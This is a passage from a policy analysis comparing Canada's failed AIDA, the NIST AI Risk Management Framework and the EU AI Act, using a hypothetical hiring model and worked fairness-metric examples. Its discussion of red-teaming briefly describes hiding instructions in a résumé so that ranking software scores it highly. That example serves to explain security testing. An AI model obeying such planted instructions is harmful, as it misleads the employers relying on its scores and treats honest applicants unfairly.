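Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance at the University of Toronto, attributes the failure to vague duties, limited public participation and a government that would not take responsibility for these errors. She considers the amendments "too little too late". By her count, the committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs, many of them critical.

These criticisms help explain why few people outside the government were eager to save AIDA, but they do not fully explain why it died. The committee stalled over a privacy tribunal and never reached the AI clauses, so a better AI law in the same bill might also have died. If the House had divided the bill in 2023, members could have debated AIDA on its merits, though they might have rejected it. However, a more popular AIDA might have given the parties a reason to settle the tribunal dispute.

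Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, an article by lawyers, lists other faults. It argues that AIDA should have covered government, which can arrest or tax people who can't switch to another provider, and that Ottawa risked a constitutional challenge by regulating matters outside federal jurisdiction. Both points also applied to the amended text. The article also objects that AIDA covered basic research and automatically treated general-purpose AI as high-risk. These objections are weaker because the amendments limited the duties to products on the market or in use and gave general-purpose systems their own category.

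A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that legislators might have written a different bill if they had seen ChatGPT first. The amendments added rules for such systems, but not until a year after ChatGPT appeared.

Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, go further and question whether AIDA was the right approach for Canada. They would rather coordinate existing rules than write new ones. Wylie's argument that the risks of AI depend on the setting partly supports them. Hiring fits this view less well, because a model that ranks job applicants can discriminate in much the same way at a bank as at a hospital, and a single rule could have covered both.

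## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. This plan was already in place while Canada's government was drafting a law with fines. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes how the agency sought advice through a public request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, according to its main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

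The AI RMF is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. Both the vendor of the applicant-ranking model and the employers who buy it could use the framework. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes it as non-binding and voluntary. The framework has no regulator or penalties, and an organisation that adopts it does not have to tell anyone.

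### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The full text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

1. Valid and reliable: the system does its intended job, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions.
2. Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
3. Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully.
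4. Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs that suits their role.
5. Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means.
6. Privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation looks for discrimination and other harmful bias and deals with it.

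The list resembles the EU's seven requirements of 2019, but the emphasis differs. The EU's experts put human agency and oversight first, whereas NIST treats validity and reliability as the condition for everything else on its list. If the ranking model cannot predict who would do a job well, it is not trustworthy, however carefully the vendor protects the résumés. Human oversight and societal well-being are not on NIST's list, although both appear later in the framework.

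NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, none of which requires an intention to discriminate. All three could affect the ranking model. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, for example from recruiters' past preference for men. Statistical bias comes from errors such as an unrepresentative sample, for instance if the training data include few older applicants. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use the output, as when a recruiter trusts a score because a computer produced it.

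The characteristics can conflict with one another, as the EU's requirements can. NIST notes that an analysis can reveal a trade-off without settling how to resolve it, and asks organisations to resolve it openly and be able to justify the result.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST measures a risk by how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The AI RMF covers harm to individuals, society and the environment, and also harm to groups, which AIDA's definition left out.

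NIST uses "risk tolerance" to mean how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limits that the law or its industry has already set, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of its own. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics, and "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgement.

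When the NIST AI Risk Management Framework was published in 2023, experts did not agree on how to measure many AI risks. Organisations can game or oversimplify a metric, and a good average can hide harm to a small group. Risks measured in the laboratory may also differ from those in real use.

NIST is firmer about extreme cases. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. The EU's experts had dropped a similar sentence from their self-assessment list, ALTAI. But here too, the organisation itself judges whether the risk is unacceptable.

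### Govern and Map

The practical part of the framework is the Core, which NIST has also published separately as *AI RMF Core* (2023). It has four functions, each with categories that describe broad outcomes. Each category has subcategories that describe narrower ones.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Establish policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
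| Map | Understand the system, its setting and its possible impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Test the system and monitor its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | 4 | 13 |

An organisation may use all 72 subcategories or only some. NIST states that they are not a checklist and that users can take the functions in any order once governance is in place. It expects most users to start with Map and to return to earlier steps as they learn more.

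Govern concerns the organisation rather than any single product. Its subcategories include an inventory of AI systems, training for staff, a safe way to retire old systems, and plans for failures in data or software from other companies. Executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under subcategory Govern 1.1, the organisation should understand, manage and document its legal obligations. In its advice, NIST gives the example of hiring, where a badly designed system can create legal risks by disadvantaging people with disabilities.

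Map concerns a particular system. The vendor would record what the ranking model is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and how people will oversee it. It would also record its risk tolerance and estimate the likelihood and size of each possible impact, using evidence such as complaints and reports of incidents at other companies. NIST wants the team to seek outside views, including from communities that the system may affect. By the end, the vendor should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the product. If the model learns from recruiters' past invitations, the vendor might decide to find better data first.

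### Measure

Measure is the function closest to an audit. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis by the US privacy group EPIC, interprets it as a call for regular tests of validity, reliability, transparency, accountability, safety, security and fairness. NIST wants these tests before release and during use.

Under Measure 1.1, the organisation first selects ways to measure the risks it found in Map, "starting with the most significant AI risks". It must also document any risks that it will not or cannot measure. This is useful because a report that covers only what was easy to measure can look complete. For instance, if the vendor does not test for disability bias because it has no data on disability, an employer should be able to see that in the documentation. Measure 1.2 asks the organisation to check regularly whether its metrics are still appropriate.

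Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. The vendor could therefore meet it with a first-party audit by employees from another team. NIST's *Measure* advises using separate testing teams and checking that they have enough independence, standing and resources. This would help catch faults that people overlook in their own work, but it would not help much if the testers and developers report to the same sales director. The subcategory also covers consulting users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a vendor with a high tolerance could decide to consult nobody.

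The second category, with 13 subcategories, covers the tests. Under Measure 2.1, organizations should document the test sets, metrics and tools. Without these details, nobody can repeat a test or see what it left out. A claim that the ranking model is "95% accurate" means little until the reader knows which applicants were in the test set and what counted as a correct score. Test conditions should also resemble those in which people will use the system (Measure 2.3). A model tested on applications for office jobs may behave differently when a hospital uses it to recruit nurses.

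Under Measure 2.5, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable. NIST warns about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things that developers cannot observe directly, and gives "hireability" as an example. Developers should show that a proxy has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The ranking model is weak on this point because its scores predict recruiters' invitations rather than applicants' suitability. To test construct validity, the vendor might compare the scores with the later job performance of people whom employers hired, but the comparison would be incomplete because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

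Measure 2.6, on safety, comes closest to setting a pass mark. The organisation must demonstrate that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" and that the system can fail safely, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. The subcategory matters less for hiring than for driving or medicine, because NIST defines safety in terms of danger to life, health, property and the environment.

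Measure 2.7 covers security. NIST suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and metrics such as how long they take to get past its defences. A red team might hide text in a résumé that tells the ranking software to give it a high score, or try to extract other applicants' personal details. The team should record what it tried as well as what succeeded, since a report of no successful attacks could mean that the testers made little effort.

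Measure 3.3 recommends that users and affected communities, including job applicants, have ways to report problems and appeal outcomes. Canada's amended bill would only have required employers to collect comments from the system's users, who are recruiters.

### One model and three measures of fairness

Under Measure 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. In much longer accompanying advice, NIST suggests that developers identify the kinds of harm and the groups at risk, measure the harm, and investigate large differences between groups and within them. It also suggests that they look for data, such as postcodes, that can stand in for race or another protected characteristic, and involve the affected communities in designing metrics for the particular use.

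NIST names several general metrics, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and leaves the choice to the organisation. The choice can determine the result. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and the ranking model places 125 of the men and 75 of the women in the top fifth. Recruiters who read every application without seeing the scores would invite 100 men and 60 women. The vendor treats these 160 people as the suitable applicants, of whom 80 men and 48 women are in the model's top fifth.

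| Metric | What it compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who reach the top fifth | 25% | 15% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of suitable applicants who reach the top fifth | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The share of suitable applicants, and also the share of unsuitable applicants, who reach the top fifth | 80% and 11% | 80% and 6% |

The model favours men by demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 0.6, but treats men and women the same by equal opportunity. Equalised odds shows that an unsuitable man is nearly twice as likely as an unsuitable woman to reach the top. All three calculations are correct, and the vendor could satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11 by documenting only the most favourable one.

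Other subcategories make this harder for a vendor that applies them honestly. The Playbook entry for Measure 1.1 suggests recording the metrics that the organisation considered but did not use, which would reveal the choice. An assessor applying Measure 2.5 would ask how the vendor knows who is suitable. If recruiters overlooked qualified women, those women are missing from the 60, and the equal opportunity figure of 80% does not reflect their exclusion.

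NIST also suggests that organisations define acceptable levels of difference between groups and decide in advance what to do if the system exceeds them. They should take account of the law, ethical standards and their own policies and business requirements. A conscientious US vendor might set its limit at 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, but another might choose 0.6 and cite business requirements.

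### Manage, and the vendor's evidence

In Manage, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, ranks the risks and plans a response to the most important. It can mitigate a risk, avoid it, transfer it (for instance through insurance) or accept it. It should be able to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and should tell affected communities about incidents and errors. Under Manage 1.4, it should also document the remaining risks to buyers and users. An employer could ask the vendor for this document before signing a contract.

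The vendor might hold the following evidence for one subcategory of each function.

| Subcategory | Outcome | The vendor's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.3 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Signed minutes in which the chief executive reviewed the known risks and approved the release |
| Map 5.1 | The organisation documents the likelihood and size of each impact | A risk register that estimates how many qualified women a year lose interviews, with the data behind the estimate |
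| Measure 2.11 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | A test report with the dataset, the metrics and an impact ratio of 0.6 for women |
| Manage 1.3 | The organisation plans and documents its response to high-priority risks | A decision to remove names and gendered words, a second test with a ratio of 0.65, and a decision to accept the remaining difference |

An auditor could check every item in the last column and might find that the minutes are missing, or that the second test used different applicants from the first. But if the records are in order, the vendor has achieved all four outcomes and can keep selling a model that places women in the top fifth 65% as often as men.

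### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

Most of NIST's practical advice is in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework. For each subcategory, it explains the purpose, suggests actions, lists questions for organisations to answer in their documentation and refers to further reading. NIST says users may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

The Playbook makes the framework more concrete without making it stricter. Measure 2.11 is a single sentence, whereas its Playbook entry has dozens of suggestions, including named statistical tests. Some of the Playbook's questions come from other governments' work. The entry on safety, for example, contains two of ALTAI's questions on auditability, including whether independent third parties can audit the system.

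A profile adapts the framework to a technology, an industry or a type of use. On 26 July 2024 NIST published the Generative AI Profile, for models that produce text, images and other content. It describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions under each function. One of these risks is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false information.

The ranking model produces only a score, so the profile would not add much for it. If the vendor added a language model to summarise each résumé for recruiters, the summary could invent a qualification or leave out the explanation for a career break, and the model might reproduce personal details from its training data. The profile's actions, as listed by myctrl.tools, include red-teaming for leaks of training data and bias benchmarks that suit the particular use. These are more specific than anything in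 the original Core, but the vendor would still have to decide which benchmark suits a résumé summary and what score is good enough.

### How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

Contracts are the simplest way to make the AI RMF enforceable. A public agency or private employer that makes the framework a condition of purchase can sue a vendor that agrees to follow it and then doesn't, even though NIST has no power over the vendor.

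NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, so if the contract merely required the vendor to "follow the NIST AI RMF", the vendor could leave out Measure 2.11 and argue that it had complied. A careful buyer would name the subcategories it wants and set the numerical thresholds that the framework leaves out. For example, it could require an evaluation under Measure 2.11 on its own applicants, with an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

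Guidance can also influence what regulators and courts regard as reasonable care. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators might use a related NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, as a benchmark of diligence even though it is voluntary. The AI RMF could be used in the same way. A company accused of negligence would then find it awkward to explain why it had ignored well-known federal guidance.

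State legislatures have gone further by offering legal protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A company could use compliance with the latest version of the AI RMF, or an equivalent framework, as a defence only if it had also discovered the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and corrected it. In 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature postponed it to allow time for changes, so a vendor should check the current text before relying on this defence.

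The Texas law passed in 2025, with effect from January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. However, the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, and a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent. The vendor of a model that ranked women lower by accident would probably not have broken this law, so it would not need the defence.

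Both laws raise the question of what it means to comply with a framework that NIST says is not a checklist. A prosecutor might argue that a company that skipped the fairness tests had not complied, and the company would reply that NIST lets users choose which subcategories to apply. In practice, a state attorney general or a judge, rather than NIST, could decide which subcategories are essential. The defence also gives companies a reason to keep better records, since they would need to prove what they had done.

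### Whether anyone can fail

The obvious criticism of the AI RMF is that an organisation cannot fail it. The organisation chooses the subcategories, metrics, limits and assessors, and it can respond to a bad result by accepting the risk. It does not have to show its records to anyone outside. In Bovens's terms, there is an actor but no forum, unless a customer, court or regulator acts as one. A company can also advertise that it "uses the NIST framework" after doing very little, and its customers may wrongly assume that a federal agency has approved the product.

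Effective risk management needs accountability, clear responsibilities and suitable incentives, and NIST acknowledges in the 2023 text that using the framework "alone will not" bring these about. Effective risk management also depends on the commitment of senior managers. This is a serious limitation for the ranking model, because the vendor earns money from employers while applicants bear most of the harm. The vendor may sincerely consider a risk tolerable when the applicants would not.

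The main argument for the framework is that it is adaptable. NIST wrote it for products as different as hiring software and power-station controls, and before most companies had any experience selling chatbots. No single set of thresholds could have suited all these products. A small company can start with a few subcategories, and a large one can add AI to its existing procedures for cybersecurity and privacy. Binding rules can use the framework's terms as a common vocabulary and add their own limits, as the contract with the ratio of 0.8 would.

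Both sides have a point. The need for adaptability explains why NIST could not set one impact ratio for every AI system, but it does not justify letting an organisation keep its chosen ratio secret or choose it after seeing the test results. NIST could have asked every user to set limits before testing and publish them, without prescribing a number. The Playbook suggests defining acceptable limits, but only as one option among many.

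NIST can also be more exact when it works on a narrower problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. A buyer can use the grades to compare two models on the same task, but not to determine how large a difference between men and women is acceptable, because that is partly a moral and legal judgement.

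NIST offered no evidence in 2023 on whether the framework reduces harm. It planned to develop ways of evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including measurable improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems, and encouraged users to evaluate their own progress. Its website collects examples of organisations that use the AI RMF. These can show that the framework is usable, but not what would have happened without it.

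The framework's effect would be difficult to evaluate properly. The first companies to adopt voluntary guidance are probably more careful than others, so their products might be safer even if the guidance did nothing. Two companies that both "use the AI RMF" may also apply almost none of the same subcategories. A study of hiring tools could partly address these problems by recording which subcategories each vendor applied and having outsiders measure the impact ratios before and after. Until someone does such work, the best argument for the framework is that its questions are sensible.

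### The revision

NIST intended the AI RMF to change over time and expected to hold a formal review by 2028. Before then, the White House called for a revision in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

The text this affects includes one of the six categories in Govern, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and a subcategory of Map that asks for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. The Core does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, but it has a subcategory on environmental impact, for which the Playbook suggests tracking greenhouse gas emissions.

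The future of Measure 2.11 is less clear. Testing a product for bias is different from promoting diversity among the staff who build it, and the instruction does not mention bias or fairness as such. NIST could remove everything on the White House's list and leave the subcategory intact. But if NIST weakened it, the ranking vendor would lose the part of the framework most relevant to its product. The laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply, and Govern 1.1 would still call for the vendor to understand them.

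The revision could also change state law without a vote in the state. The Texas defence refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, and the Colorado law as passed referred to the latest version of the AI RMF. If NIST deletes a test from a document cited in such a law, a company may no longer need to run that test to qualify for protection. Legislators could avoid this by citing a particular version, but that would tie companies to guidance that may become outdated.

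In mid-2026, NIST's website still described version 1.0 of the AI RMF as under revision, so the websites that describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as already published appear to be wrong. The next version may not be called 2.0, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and would call a smaller update 1.1. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

The framework has kept its name so far. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their vocabulary, but that legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST updated its general page on AI the next day. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

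NIST has continued to work on profiles, and on 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for one on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will guide operators towards specific practices for managing risk when they use AI. The concept note is an early outline, so operators have nothing to follow yet. But a profile for a few industries could recommend particular tests, and perhaps limits, that would make no sense in a framework for everyone.

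## The EU AI Act's duties and conformity assessment

Much of what NIST recommends to everyone is compulsory in the EU for certain AI systems. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and show before sale that they have done so. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The vendor of the applicant-ranking model has until 2 December 2027 to comply.

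Under the Act, a developer that sells an AI system under its own name is a "provider". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act also covers companies based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. An American vendor whose model ranks applicants for a job in Lyon would have the same duties as a French one.

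### What became of the seven requirements

Recital 27 of the Act repeats the seven requirements of the 2019 ethics guidelines. Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own. The binding articles cover some of the requirements closely and others hardly at all.

| Requirement of 2019 | Binding on high-risk systems | Left to recitals or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14) | The wider aim of supporting human autonomy |
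| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality (Article 10); privacy remains a matter for data protection law | Little |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13) | Openness beyond what buyers and authorities need |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for bias (Article 10) and accessibility for people with disabilities (Article 16) | Diverse development teams and the participation of affected groups |
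| Societal and environmental well-being | Reports of serious environmental harm (Article 73) | Energy efficiency and most other environmental effects |
| Accountability | Quality management, conformity assessment, complaints and fines (Articles 17, 43, 85 and 99) | Independent audits of most systems |

Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, and the member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct for the matters in the last column. The article names the 2019 guidelines as a possible source for these codes. Of the seven requirements, well-being has the weakest coverage in the Act, perhaps because a developer can test a product for bias more easily than it can estimate the product's effect on society.

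The Guidelines were meant for all AI, but the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems. A company that uses AI to recommend films has almost none of these duties, though it must still avoid the practices the Act prohibits.

### Why the ranking model is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that needs an outside check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

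A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The vendor cannot, because its model profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, and Annex III systems that do this are always high-risk. The vendor therefore could not argue, as an employer in New York can, that recruiters treat the score as only one consideration among several.

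A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the legislators kept it in a shorter form. The registration at least lets a regulator find the companies that consider themselves exempt, which New York's regulator cannot do.

### The duties in Articles 9 to 17

| Article | What the vendor must produce | Number in the law |
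|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A list of foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, measures against them, and tests | None. The vendor sets its own thresholds before testing |
| 10, data | Records of where the data came from and how the vendor prepared them, and a check for bias and gaps | None. Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | A file on the model's purpose, design, data, tests and limits | None for performance. The vendor keeps the file for ten years |
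| 12, logs | Software that automatically records events during use | None for performance. The vendor and the employer keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 13, transparency | Instructions that let employers interpret the scores and know the model's limits | None |
| 14, human oversight | Features that let recruiters understand, ignore or override the scores | None for hiring. For remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match |
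| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared accuracy levels, and protection against errors and attacks | None. Levels must be "appropriate" |
| 17, quality management | Written policies on 13 subjects, including testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities | None |

Like AIDA and the NIST framework, the Act gives no minimum impact ratio. But it does require the vendor to choose its thresholds in advance, which NIST only suggests. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the vendor to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

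Suppose the vendor decides in January that women must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and a test in March gives 0.65. The model has failed, and the vendor cannot honestly declare that it complies. If the vendor had written down 0.6 in January, the same model would have passed. An authority could later object that 0.6 was not appropriate for hiring, but the Act contains no figure it could cite. The vendor could also test the model informally first, then choose a threshold it knows the model will meet.

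Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment, but before sale the vendor does. The article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users, so it could exclude an employer's habit of never interviewing anyone over 50.

#### Data and the test for bias

Article 10 comes closest to addressing the ranking model's main fault. The vendor has to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data should also be as free of errors as possible, given the system's purpose. Records of recruiters' past invitations could be accurate and still be biased, so correcting typing errors alone would not meet the article's requirements.

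To test for ethnic bias, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The 2019 guidelines left this conflict to the developer to resolve. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now addresses it in a new Article 4a. The vendor may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Employers may do the same but do not have to.

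One of the conditions is that other parties may not receive or access the data. This protects applicants, but it could make an independent audit for ethnic bias harder. An outside auditor might have to give the vendor a test to run and accept the results without seeing the individual records.

#### Documentation, instructions and accuracy

The technical file must be much more detailed than the "general terms" that would have satisfied AIDA in 2022. Annex IV requires the vendor to state what the model is designed to optimise, explain its main design choices and trade-offs, and include dated test reports signed by the people responsible. The vendor would have to write that the model predicts recruiters' invitations, and a reader could then ask why it does not predict performance at work. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.

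The employer receives only the instructions, not the whole file. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the vendor to declare the model's accuracy in those instructions, along with the metric it used. Article 13 also requires them to include the model's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A cautious vendor would include the impact ratio for women, but that qualifier could let a less forthcoming vendor leave it out.

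The Act separates robustness, which concerns errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which concerns attackers. A résumé in an odd format would test the ranking model's robustness, while one with hidden instructions to score it highly would test its cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these rules and want benchmarks and standards to connect the legal terms with machine learning research. Until these exist, two vendors can run very different tests and both claim an "appropriate" level of robustness or cybersecurity.

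### How the vendor assesses itself

For hiring tools, the conformity assessment before sale takes the form of "internal control", a first-party assessment whose steps appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Once the duties apply, the vendor will:

1. verify that its quality management system meets Article 17
2. examine its technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems
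3. verify that its development process and its plan for monitoring the model after sale match the documentation
4. sign an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance
5. add the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods
6. register itself and the model in the EU database.

The vendor can then sell the model without any outsider having read the file, repeated a test or interviewed the developers. It sends the file to an authority only if the authority requests it. If the file contains an impact ratio of 0.65, the first person outside the company to see that figure might be an official who opens an investigation years later.

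The public will be able to read the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use in the database entry, including the declared accuracy and any figures for particular groups. New York City keeps no such register, but it requires impact ratios and an independent auditor to calculate them.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) also covers exceptional cases under Article 46, in which an authority can temporarily authorise a system before the provider has completed the assessment. Valid reasons include public security and the protection of life, but not an employer's wish to fill a vacancy quickly.

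### When a notified body has to check

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out third-party assessments. *Article 43* of the EU AI Act sets out when a provider needs one.

| Type of system | Procedure | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, including hiring, education, credit and policing | Internal control | No |
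| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body | Only if the provider wants one |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body | Yes |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products with their own EU safety law | The procedure in that law | Depends on the product |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law. Few exist yet for the AI Act, so providers of biometric systems would currently need a notified body to assess their systems. If a system is intended for the police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead.

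Assessment by an outside notified body is much closer to an audit than internal control is. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. When necessary, it can have full access to the training and test data. It can also demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the model itself, including its parameters, only if all other reasonable means have failed. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body later carries out periodic audits.

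The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as platforms do with their auditors under the Digital Services Act. But the provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and choose the most lenient. Notified bodies may not sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

If the vendor used this procedure for the ranking model, an assessor could change the names on résumés, compare the scores and refuse a certificate. There is no set threshold, so the assessor, rather than the vendor, would have to decide how large a difference is too large.

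A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means either an unplanned change that affects its compliance or a change in its intended purpose. The vendor could describe its yearly retraining in the original assessment and argue that each new version was a planned change. It would then avoid repeating the paperwork every year, but a retrained model could rank women lower than its predecessor did and still not need a new assessment. The vendor would still have to monitor the model and manage the risk.

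### Surveillance after sale

The Act relies on checks after sale to make up for the missing check before it. The vendor must collect information on how the model performs in use and correct faults. Market surveillance authorities in each member state can obtain the vendor's documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other methods have proved insufficient.

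If an authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Canada's minister would have lacked this power. Under AIDA, a vendor could have answered a finding of bias by showing that it had done all the required tests, whereas an EU vendor could be ordered to fix the model even if its documentation were complete.

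Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can also obtain the vendor's documentation. Since the Digital Omnibus, their requests under the Act go through the market surveillance authority instead of directly to the vendor, but they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

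A person or organisation that suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. Someone significantly affected by a decision can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. A rejected applicant might use the answer to challenge a mistaken identity or an unexplained low score.

#### Incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner after a death or a major disruption of infrastructure. Under the Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. Canada's amended bill would probably not have required a report in that case.

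In practice, the vendor may see only that women score lower, and must then work out whether this is unlawful. The vendor has little reason to conclude quickly that it is. Employers must also report serious incidents to the vendor and the authority, which helps if an employer notices the pattern first.

#### The AI Office

National authorities will supervise the ranking vendor. But the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole power to enforce the Act against most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a hiring tool, and against AI systems within very large platforms. The Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its system, and appoint independent experts and auditors. For platforms, the Office will start with the risk assessments and audits they already produce under the Digital Services Act, so weaknesses in those audits could also affect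 enforcement of the AI Act.

### What employers have to do

An employer that uses the ranking model must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the model, and have it overseen by competent people with the authority to disregard a score. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under AIDA, applicants would have had to look for this information on the employer's website.

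Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the ranking model would have to carry out an assessment and publish a summary in the EU database, but a supermarket chain that buys the same model would not, even if it rejected far more applicants. The distinction makes sense for benefits or policing, where the state has special power over people, but it is hard to justify for hiring.

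### Fines

Member states write the detailed rules on penalties within the Act's limits.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and notified bodies | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. With a turnover of €10 million, the vendor could pay at most €300,000 for neglecting its duties as a provider, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies for the last two kinds of breach.

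### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable

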